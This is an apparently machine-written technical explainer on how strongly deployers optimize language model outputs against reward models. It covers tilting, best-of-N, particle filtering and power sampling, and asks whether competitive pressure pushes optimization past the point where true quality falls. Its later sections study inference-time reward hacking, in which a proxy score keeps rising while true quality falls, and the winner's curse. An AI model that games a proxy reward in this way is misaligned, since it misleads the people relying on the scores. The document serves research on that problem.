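# Competitive pressure to optimize language model outputs beyond safe strength

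## The settings that control how hard a language model's output is optimized

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the software around it draws an answer at random from those probabilities, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A deployer, the company or person who chooses how a model runs and offers its answers to users, can improve on these random draws with a reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers. The deployer can use the scores to make high-scoring answers somewhat more likely, or to search hard for the highest-scoring answer the language model can produce. A few numerical settings determine which of these happens, and the deployer can change them without retraining.

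Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the model has only three possible answers. A one-line reply has probability 0.75, a solid paragraph 0.20 and a long, confident essay 0.05. The reward model scores them 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. These numbers come from a toy example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), where the answers have no content. Plain sampling returns the one-line reply 75% of the time, while maximizing the score always returns the essay. Tilting lies between the two. It multiplies each probability by exp(λ × score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 1, the probabilities shift slightly to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. With λ = 5, they become 0.19, 0.11 and 0.70, and with λ = 10, tilting returns the essay 99% of the time.

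The essay may be the best of the three explanations for the user, or it may be fluent and wrong in a way that the reward model fails to detect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward from the true reward. The proxy reward is the computable score, usually from a trained reward model. The true reward is the quality that the score is supposed to track, such as correctness or helpfulness, and a deployer usually cannot observe it at the moment of use. The base model is the language model that supplies the candidate answers before they are scored.

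The last basic quantity measures how far selection has moved the output from the base model. This is usually the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats. In the sky example, tilting with λ = 5 moves the output 1.5 nats from the base model, and always returning the essay moves it 3.0 nats, which is ln(1/0.05). This number is worth watching because, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a small divergence implies that the new distribution largely preserves what the base model could already do.

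### What tilting optimizes

Tilting may look like an arbitrary recipe, but it is the exact solution to a natural problem. Among all distributions over answers, find the one that maximizes

expected proxy reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the base model.

The factor 1/λ is a price: with λ = 5, each nat of movement has to earn at least 0.2 of reward.

The proof starts from the definition of the tilt, t = p × exp(λr) / Z, where p is the base model's probability of an answer, r is the answer's proxy reward, t is its tilted probability, and Z is the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = (ln(t/p) + ln Z) / λ. Substituting this into the objective for any candidate distribution q leaves (ln Z − KL(q‖t)) / λ, where KL(q‖t) is the KL divergence of q from the tilt. Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q is the tilt, so the tilt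 scores highest. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) states this as an identity, in which any other distribution scores below the tilt by exactly its KL divergence from the tilt divided by λ. In the sky example with λ = 5, the tilt scores 0.29 on the objective, always returning the essay scores 0.22, and the untouched base model scores 0.09.

As λ falls to 0, the penalty for moving away from the base model grows so large that the solution is the base model itself. As λ grows without bound, the penalty vanishes, and the solution is what Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, call plain reward maximization, though only over answers that the base model can produce. Most papers on the subject call λ an inverse temperature, as physicists would, but the notation varies. Wang and colleagues write β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*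 uses λ for the temperature itself, so a small value means a strong tilt. Beirami and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by β, so a small value again means a strong tilt.

Nobody can sample from the exact tilt of a real language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even the next token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text so far, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Deployers therefore approximate the tilt, and the other settings come from these approximations.

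### Drawing several answers and choosing one

Best-of-N is the simplest approximation and a very popular one. The deployer draws N answers independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The procedure has no λ. It is the same as the base model when N = 1, and it approaches maximization as N grows. In the sky example, it returns the essay whenever at least one of the N draws contains it, which happens 19% of the time with N = 4, 56% with N = 16 and 96% with N = 64.

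Soft best-of-N reintroduces λ. The deployer again draws and scores N answers, but then picks one at random using a softmax, which gives each answer a chance proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0, every answer has an equal chance, which is equivalent to a single draw from the base model. The behaviour under strong optimization depends on whether the deployer raises λ or N.

If N stays fixed and λ rises, the softmax sharpens until it always picks the top candidate. Soft best-of-N is then the same as best-of-N and cannot optimize any harder. With N = 4, the sky essay appears at most 19% of the time, however large λ becomes, because 81% of batches do not contain it.

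If λ stays fixed and N rises, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(λ/2)/N, and that the 1/N rate is in general the best possible. The bound grows quickly with λ, so guaranteeing a close match to a strongly tilted distribution takes many more samples. Three samples guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats at λ = 1, but about 370 are needed at λ = 5. This is a worst-case bound, and many reward distributions need fewer samples.

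### Selecting while the answer is still unfinished

Best-of-N uses as much computation on an answer that goes wrong in its first line as on a good one. Sequential Monte Carlo decoding, also called particle filtering, avoids some of this waste by selecting among partial answers (particles). It repeats three steps.

1. Extend: the base model continues each particle by one block of text.
2. Weight: a process reward model, which is a reward model for unfinished answers, scores each particle, and the particle's weight is its new score divided by its old one.
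3. Resample: the software draws a new set of the same size, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising particles get cloned and poor ones tend to disappear.

When the answers are complete, the software picks one at random, with probability proportional to its final weight. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 particles by default, with blocks of 64 tokens for computer code and 512 for mathematics, where a reward model needs a longer stretch of reasoning to give a meaningful score. It resamples only when the weights have become too uneven. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the resampling step never runs, the procedure simply draws complete answers and picks one in proportion to its weight. If the weight is exp(λ × proxy reward), this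 is exactly soft best-of-N.

In sequential Monte Carlo, the number of particles is the search width, but a wider search does not necessarily push the output harder toward the maximum. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output approaches the target distribution as particles are added, with an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of their number, so four times as many particles halve the bound. The proof requires that no single step be far likelier under the target than under the base model, and that the scores of partial answers be reasonably accurate on average. If the target is a tilt with λ = 5, using a thousand particles approximates that tilt more closely, but the deployer must also raise λ to approach maximization.

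Beam search also extends and scores partial answers, but it always keeps the top scorers and discards the rest. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two numbers that enlarge the search, the beam width (how many partial answers survive each step) and the number of samples drawn from each survivor. Increasing both moves the output toward the highest-scoring answer. According to Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) in *Rollout Roulette*, beam search treats the scores as exact, while particle filtering allows for error in them by giving weaker candidates some chance of survival.

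The boundary is less firm in practice than in theory. When one particle's weight is far larger than all the others, resampling fills the set with copies of that particle, and *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) calls the result a "greedy-like search". Selection is then nearly deterministic, even though the deployer has not changed λ.

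### One scale for λ and N

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. The effect of N doesn't depend on that scale, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. To compare the two settings, theorists replace each proxy reward with its percentile among the base model's answers, written as a number x between 0 and 1. For an answer drawn from the base model, every value of x is then equally likely, and the average is 0.5.

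On this scale, best-of-N returns the largest of N uniform random numbers, which has density N × x^(N−1) and mean N/(N+1). The KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N−1) ln x under this density. Since ln x averages −1/N, the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N. An answer at percentile x outscores a new sample from the base model with probability x, so N/(N+1) is also the win rate of best-of-N against its base model when answers are compared by proxy reward.

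The tilt has density proportional to exp(λx) and mean 1/(1−e^(−λ)) − 1/λ. Setting the two means equal converts one setting into the other.

| N in best-of-N | Mean percentile | λ with the same mean | KL of best-of-N (nats) | KL of the tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 17 | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 65 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

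Beyond the first few rows, λ ≈ N + 1. Each further doubling of N doubles the number of answers the deployer must generate and adds a little under 0.7 nats.

Best-of-N and a tilt with the same mean still produce different distributions. At N = 4, best-of-N returns an answer from the bottom half of the base model's range 6% of the time, compared with 8% for the matching tilt. The tilt also reaches the top 1% slightly more often. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that for one-step outputs the two coincide exactly only if the proxy reward follows a shifted exponential distribution, which percentiles do not. Best-of-Poisson, a variant from Khalaf and colleagues in which N is random, comes closer to the tilt. Its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilt with the same mean by at most 0.007 nats.

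The formulas for best-of-N also assume that the samples are independent, that rewards are continuous and that no two answers tie. Real outputs can break the last two assumptions badly. Beirami and colleagues prove that ln N − (N−1)/N is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. At most, best-of-N can always return the better one, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the sky example, the divergence cannot exceed 3.0 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where no single text has more than a tiny probability, as long as N is not enormous. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it can overstate how far a large N has moved the output.

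### The question about competition

Deployers compete for benchmark wins and users, and each deployer can raise λ, N or the search width. Will competition push these settings so high that steering by a reward model behaves like maximization?

Some argue that competition forces deployers to optimize past the safe strength, because mild optimization, which improves on the base model but deliberately stops short of the maximum, loses to any rival who does not stop. Critics have raised this objection to quantilizers, for instance, which draw at random from a top fraction of the base model's answers. Others argue that stronger optimization soon gains little, since in the table above 16 samples already reach the 94th percentile and the next 48 add about four points. They also argue that past a certain strength, the hacking threshold, true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising, so a deployer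 whose customers notice quality has a selfish reason to stop.

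## How much measured gain each increase in strength brings

The claim that stronger optimization soon brings little further gain is easiest to check for best-of-N, where the compute used depends on the number of answers generated. The result depends heavily on how gain is measured. Sampling 16 answers achieves 88% of the maximum possible gain in win rate against the base model, but raw reward score has no fixed maximum and is still rising at several hundred samples.

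### Two scales for the same gain

When the proxy reward is the judge, best-of-N beats a new answer from the base model with probability N/(N+1). The base model beats itself half the time, and the best conceivable method wins every time, so the possible improvement is 1/2. Best-of-N improves the win rate by N/(N+1) − 1/2, which equals (N−1)/(2(N+1)). Dividing by 1/2 gives its share of the possible improvement:

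(N−1)/(N+1).

The missing part is 2/(N+1), so each doubling of the cost roughly halves what is left to gain.

| Answers generated (N) | Share of possible win-rate gain | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best score if rewards are normal (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 88% | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 97% | 3.17 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 99% | 4.55 | 2.8 |
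| 1,000 | 99.8% | 5.91 | 3.2 |

When answers can tie, the gain can come with even fewer samples. In the two-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, the base model gives the better answer 50% of the time. Four samples include it 15 times out of 16, which is seven eighths of the way from 50% to certainty.

The last column of the table shows how much better one answer is than another, which win rates do not measure. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of N answers grows without limit, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. Doubling N from 64 to 128 adds about a quarter of a standard deviation, and doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 still adds about a fifth. On this scale, "most of the gain" is meaningful only relative to a stated endpoint. For example, 16 samples bring 62% of the gain that 256 samples bring, but only 54% of the gain from 1,000.

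Both columns describe the same answers. Going from 64 samples to 256 moves the average answer only from percentile 98.5 to 99.6, but it adds half a standard deviation of reward. A user who only wants something better than the base model's usual answer will hardly notice the difference. It will show up on a leaderboard that averages scores, and a customer comparing two products that both optimize may notice it too.

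A gentle tilt also needs fewer samples than a strong one to deliver most of its reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for proxy rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N obtains at least N/(N+M) of the tilted distribution's expected reward. M is one less than the ratio of exp(λ) to the base model's average of exp(λ × reward). In the sky example, M is about 1.4 at λ = 1 and about 34 at λ = 5. Sixteen samples therefore guarantee 92% of the tilted distribution's expected reward at λ = 1 but only 32% at λ = 5. With 256 samples, the guarantee at λ = 5 rises to 88%.

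Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best candidate after each block of text, instead of once at the end, generally gives similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples.

### Reward scores from 1 to 256 samples

The most complete published curves follow the normal column closely. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, report the best-of-N score at every doubling of N from 1 to 256. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback instruction set. They used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that favours answers scoring above their group's average. They then drew 256 answers from the trained model for each of 250 new prompts, so the GRPO-trained model is the base model here.

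The table gives the GRPO results from this experiment and three variations, and the share of the 256-sample gain that smaller budgets achieved.

| Setting | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | Share at 16 | Share at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-1B | −1.13 | 8.40 | 11.03 | 13.27 | 66% | 84% |
| Same, with another reward model | −1.01 | 4.65 | 5.99 | 7.09 | 70% | 86% |
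| Same as the first, with Qwen3-4B writing the answers | 13.20 | 19.24 | 21.09 | 22.64 | 64% | 84% |
| Helpful-dialogue prompts, Llama-3.2-1B | 2.04 | 12.64 | 15.73 | 18.35 | 65% | 84% |
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 0 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 | 62% | 83% |

A quarter of the largest budget gives about five sixths of the gain, and a sixteenth gives about two thirds. This supports using moderate strength, though less strongly than the win-rate formula does.

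The curves also keep rising. In the main experiment, the first doubling adds 3.4 points, the doubling from 128 to 256 adds 1.1, and the doubling to 512 adds 0.9. The gain per extra answer falls much faster than the gain per doubling. The first 15 extra answers add 9.5 points, about 0.6 each, while the 192 between N = 64 and N = 256 add 2.2 points, about 0.01 each. A deployer who pays for computation therefore has a reason to stop at a much smaller N than one who wants the top score regardless of cost.

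In each setting, the same reward model is used to train the language model, select the answer and compute the final score. The curves therefore show how much proxy reward can be gained through selection, but not how much of it is true reward.

### Accuracy when the base model is sharpened

Accuracy on questions with known answers comes closer to true reward. Some methods raise accuracy without a reward model by making answers that are already likely under the base model even likelier. One of them, power sampling, draws each answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. Since p^α = p × exp((α − 1) × ln p), this is a tilt in which the proxy reward is the answer's log-probability and λ = α − 1. With an infinite α, power sampling would always return the single most probable answer.

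Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate this distribution by repeatedly rewriting the answer. The software extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are. It makes ten such attempts before adding the next block.

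On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at α = 4 and was roughly stable from α = 2 upward. Adding rewriting steps also brought diminishing returns. Two steps per block added 3 to 4 points over none, ten added at most another 3 to 4, and further steps added almost nothing. Ten steps used 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

With no rewriting steps, the procedure reduces to low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately and needs no extra computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling, so low temperature alone brought 77% of the improvement. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8%, 62.8% and 70.6%, a share of a little over 60%. Adding two rewriting steps, a fifth of the full number, raises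 the shares to roughly 90% and 80% respectively.

On other tasks, low temperature achieved a much smaller share of power sampling's gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score rose from 27.3% to 29.3% with low temperature and to 36.4% with power sampling. Low temperature therefore achieved only 22% of the gain, although its two points amount to four questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges general helpfulness, low temperature lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59.

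The flat stretch above α = 2 is weaker evidence than it looks. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that raising α in these samplers barely changes what they do. Two versions of a block can differ in log-probability by tens of nats. When the gap is that large, the rewriting method accepts the more probable version and rejects the less probable one almost every time, whether α is 2 or 8.

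They found a similar problem in a sequential Monte Carlo version with 64 particles and α = 4. Within 64 tokens, about eight particles held nearly all the weight, and by the end all the particles descended from six distinct beginnings. The log-probabilities of the final answers hardly differed between α = 1.5 and α = 4. Under these conditions, accuracy can level off because α no longer controls the strength, not because greater strength has stopped improving accuracy.

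Talwar and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the sharpened distribution directly, which avoids the faulty samplers. With α = 4, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GPQA from 35.9% with plain sampling to 41.0%, whereas the particle sampler had given no gain (35.8%). Matching the distribution more closely did not help every model. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct did worse on MATH500 than with the particle sampler (43.6% against 46.6%), and the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training collapsed into very short answers.

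The gain also depends on the starting model. On MATH500, the particle sampler raised that untrained version from 39.0% to 70.6%. A simple selection rule, which ran 16 answers in parallel and every 64 tokens kept copies of the four most probable, reached 70.0%, or 98% of that gain. The particle sampler raised the instruction-trained version, which is closer to what a deployer would offer users, by only 3.8 points, from 73.1% to 76.9%.

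Averages over a benchmark also hide large differences between questions. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested exponents (α) of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 questions from MATH500. The model already solved one question every time at α = 2, but reached its highest accuracy on another only at α = 16. The best single exponent, 2, gave an average accuracy 13 percentage points lower than using the best exponent for each question. At α = 4 the gap was 17 points. Choosing the best of five noisy measurements for each question exaggerates these gaps somewhat.

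Their remedy adjusts α separately for each question, and it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 74.8% to 81.4% on the full benchmark. The method also takes a majority vote among its samples, so adjusting α explains only part of the improvement.

### More particles, or better use of them

Particle filtering with a process reward model also shows a steep early gain. Puri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct at 70.0% on MATH500 when it always took the most probable next token, and at 85.4% with 64 particles. With only four particles, a sixteenth as many, it passed GPT-4o's 76.2% and so achieved at least 40% of that gain. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 79.6%. With 32 particles it reached 87.0%, matching OpenAI's o1-preview, and it scored the same with 64.

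A search method can plateau before reaching the limit of the models involved. With the same reward model and the same budget of 64 generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 49.9% to 58.6% under best-of-N and to 74.4% under particle filtering, so best-of-N achieved only 36% of particle filtering's gain. For this model, DVTS, a parallel form of beam search, needed 16 times the budget to match particle filtering (128 generations versus 8).

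The quality of the reward model also affects how the gain grows with the number of particles. Puri and colleagues compared several process reward models on 100 of the questions. EurusPRM-Stage2 performed relatively poorly with few particles but caught up with the best at larger budgets. A small budget captures less of the gain when the scores are less reliable, because extra particles partly compensate for the errors.

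*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) derives how many particles are enough to sample from the target distribution to a given accuracy. The number includes the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)), where T is the number of steps in the answer and ε bounds the error in the scores of partial answers. For a 20-step answer, this factor is about 3 when ε is 1% and about 50,000 when ε is 10%, though a deployer may need far fewer particles than the formula gives. The paper's lower limit, which applies to any sampler in the worst case, grows only as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), or a factor of 3.6 in the 10% case. The theory establishes that score errors compound over long answers, but not how much computation a deployer would actually need.

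### Having a correct answer and choosing it

An optimized answer can be wrong because the base model produced no correct candidate or because the selector passed over a correct one. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, so accuracy after selection can never exceed it. The gap between coverage and 100% shows how often the base model produces no correct answer in N samples, and the gap between accuracy and coverage shows how often the selector misses a correct one.

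If each of N answers is independently correct with probability p, coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a question with p = 0.05, coverage is 56% at 16 samples and 96% at 64. Brown and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Large Language Monkeys* to explain why repeated sampling works well. The calculation assumes a selector that finds the correct answer whenever it is present.

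Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reused the data from that work to test real reward models. The data contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models, then repeatedly drew N answers from each set and selected the highest-scoring one. Coverage rose rapidly with N, but the accuracy of the selected answers often rose more slowly or levelled off, and in some cases it fell.

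Their explanation is that a larger sample contains more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and the selector succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With a perfect selector, the failure rate falls exponentially with N. For the question with p = 0.05, quadrupling N from 16 to 64 cuts it from 44% to 4%. With normally distributed scores and an imperfect reward model, the failure rate falls at best roughly as an inverse power of N. If that power were one half, quadrupling N would only halve the failure rate. If incorrect answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones, accuracy eventually falls as N grows.

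High coverage is therefore a poor guide to what a deployer will obtain. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that high coverage shows only that a correct answer is reachable, not how probability is spread over the possible answers. Sharpening can also reduce the variety that later selection needs. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match sharpened distributions, a mild exponent of 1.5 raised coverage for large numbers of samples, but coverage declined as the exponent grew further.

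A formula from Xiao and colleagues helps to identify which limit a flat curve has reached. Let P be the probability that a power-sampled answer is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, both at the current α. The slope of accuracy as α increases is then exactly

P × (1 − P) × δ.

The same calculation works for any tilt, with λ in place of α and the proxy reward in place of log-probability. The slope can be near zero for three different reasons:

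- P is close to 1, and there is nothing left to gain.
- P is close to 0, and the current distribution contains too few correct answers for a slightly stronger tilt to help.
- δ is close to 0, and the proxy reward no longer separates right from wrong at this strength.

When the selector limits the gain, the deployer gains more from a better reward model than from a larger λ or N. The better reward model makes harder optimization worthwhile again, so a plateau measured with one selector doesn't rule out later gains from stronger settings. An exact checker, such as a proof verifier, eliminates the selector's losses and makes accuracy equal to coverage. With such a checker, if only one answer in 1,000 is correct, 64 samples achieve just 27% of the gain from 256, and 16 samples achieve 7%.

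## When stronger optimization starts to lower true quality

When a learned reward model chooses among sampled answers, drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse. The model scores some answers too high, and the harder a deployer selects for high scores, the more often the selected answer is one of these. With an exact checker, extra samples may waste computation, but they cannot make the chosen answer worse.

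### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues trace the problem to the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. Some bidders overestimate what an item is worth and others underestimate it. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated, so the winner tends to overpay. In best-of-N, the reward model's scores correspond to the bids.

Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores 2.5 above average, and the highest-scoring of 256 scores 4.0 above average. In both cases, half of that gain is true reward and half is error. Choosing from more answers therefore makes the score overstate quality by more, but quality still rises.

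The winner's curse alone therefore makes the score misleading without making the answer worse. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, so that beyond some score, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. This is plausible because a reward model learns from typical answers and may misjudge the unusual ones that turn up when N is large.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between David's and Raymond's loads. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 had numbered steps but halved David's load instead of Sarah's to find Raymond's, giving 50 pounds instead of 100. On another question, the same reward model ranked a short,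 correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

### Why there is often a single peak

The hacking threshold is the strength at which true reward starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues study it for methods with one strength setting, such as best-of-N and tilting, where raising the setting always increases the odds of a higher-scoring answer relative to a lower-scoring one. They prove that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as strength increases or changes direction exactly once.

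The theorem needs one more assumption, which a short calculation for best-of-N reveals. Let r(x) be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile x. The expected true reward of best-of-N is the integral of r(x) × N × x^(N−1). Integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to N gives its slope:

∫ r′(x) × x^N × |ln x| dx.

The slope is a weighted sum of the rises and falls of r, and a larger N puts more weight on high percentiles. If r rises up to some percentile and then falls, increasing N shifts weight from the rise to the fall, so the slope can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

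If r changes direction more than once, the average true reward can too as optimization gets stronger. Suppose that true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.61 at N = 3, about 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. The published proof misses such cases because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength setting. It is therefore reasonable to expect a single peak when r has one peak, but this is not guaranteed.

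A toy example from Khalaf and colleagues satisfies the extra assumption. True reward is proportional to x^12 × (1 − x), where x is the score's percentile as a fraction, and is scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The expected true reward of best-of-N is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)).

| N | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
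|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.37 |
| 156 | 0.994 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Quality peaks at N = 12 or 13. Beyond N = 156, a deployer would do better to return a single random answer, although the proxy score is still rising.

### A bound from the reward model's average error

The location of the peak depends on how accurate the reward model is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure its inaccuracy by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's answers. They then ask how far best-of-N falls short of a better target distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

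C × ln(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

C measures how rare the target's answers are under the base model. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the base model, averaged over answers drawn from the target. The bound holds once N exceeds a multiple of C × ln(1/ε).

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can exploit errors on rare answers. An answer with base probability p appears among N draws with probability at most N × p, so best-of-N can return it at most N times as often as the base model does. The average squared error of the returned answers is therefore at most N × ε², and their average error is at most √N × ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1, the full range of the reward, and no longer guarantees anything.

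Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows as ε^(−2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore raises the best N less than fivefold.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at about the rate of the second term, because the errors fall on rare answers that are likely to appear when N is large. A real reward model with the same average error may have its errors elsewhere, so the bound gives an upper limit on the damage but not the point at which a decline begins. Huang and colleagues add that a deployer may be unable to determine the critical N, especially for an individual prompt.

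### Correct and incorrect answers in the upper tail

Yano and colleagues, who treat selection as a contest between the top-scoring correct and incorrect answers, obtain an explicit threshold by assuming more about the scores. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover

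n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

The formula applies when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have more widely spread scores. As the sample grows, the wider spread comes to matter more than the higher mean. The other combinations of mean and spread produce the other three patterns Khalaf and colleagues describe.

| Accuracy as N grows | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | Higher average score | Wider spread |
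|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline | Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers |

Because the formula squares a ratio and then exponentiates it, small changes in the reward model can greatly change the crossover n*. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 when the spread gap is 0.5, about 259 when it is 0.3, and about 268,000 when it is 0.2. If a deployer estimates the spread gap at 0.3 and is off by up to 10%, the true crossover could be anywhere from about 100 to about 950.

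Yano and colleagues caution that n* marks where incorrect answers catch up, not the exact best N, though the two agreed well in their simulations. A direct calculation for the first case assumes that half of the base model's answers are correct, with σc = 1 and σw = 1.5. Accuracy rises from 50% with one answer to a peak of about 65% at N = 5, then falls to 50% at N = 64 and 36% at N = 256.

Yano and colleagues also report the means and variances of real scores. For GSM8K answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, inserting their figures into the formula gives very different crossovers for different reward models:

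- about 18 for the Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2
- about 22 for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B
- about 125 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B
- about 280 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B
- in the billions or beyond for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

These values are rough because the published figures summarize many problems at once and the real scores are skewed. They still show that a safe N for one reward model may be far too high for another, even with the same language model and questions.

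### Measured rises and falls

The best-known curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of true reward and trained smaller proxies on its judgments. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward under best-of-N as

d × (α − β × d),

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, which trains the language model on the proxy's scores, they replaced the second d with ln d.

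The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Quality can therefore decline slowly as N grows. If the peak is at N = 64, the curve retains 96% of the maximum gain at N = 256 and 87% at N = 1,000, and it reaches zero near N = 890,000. A deployer who slightly overshoots such a peak loses little. The normal-score example above falls much faster, so knowing the height and location of the peak is not enough to predict how much quality an overshoot will lose.

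Khalaf and colleagues used the same gold-and-proxy design with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote the answers, and an established reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels.

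Rise-and-fall curves appeared even with clean labels. They were more pronounced with corrupted labels and clearer when the proxy had less training data. Optimizing against some proxies lowered gold reward from the start, and in a few runs gold reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large N. All four patterns therefore occur in experiments as well as in theory, although the "true" reward there is itself a model's score.

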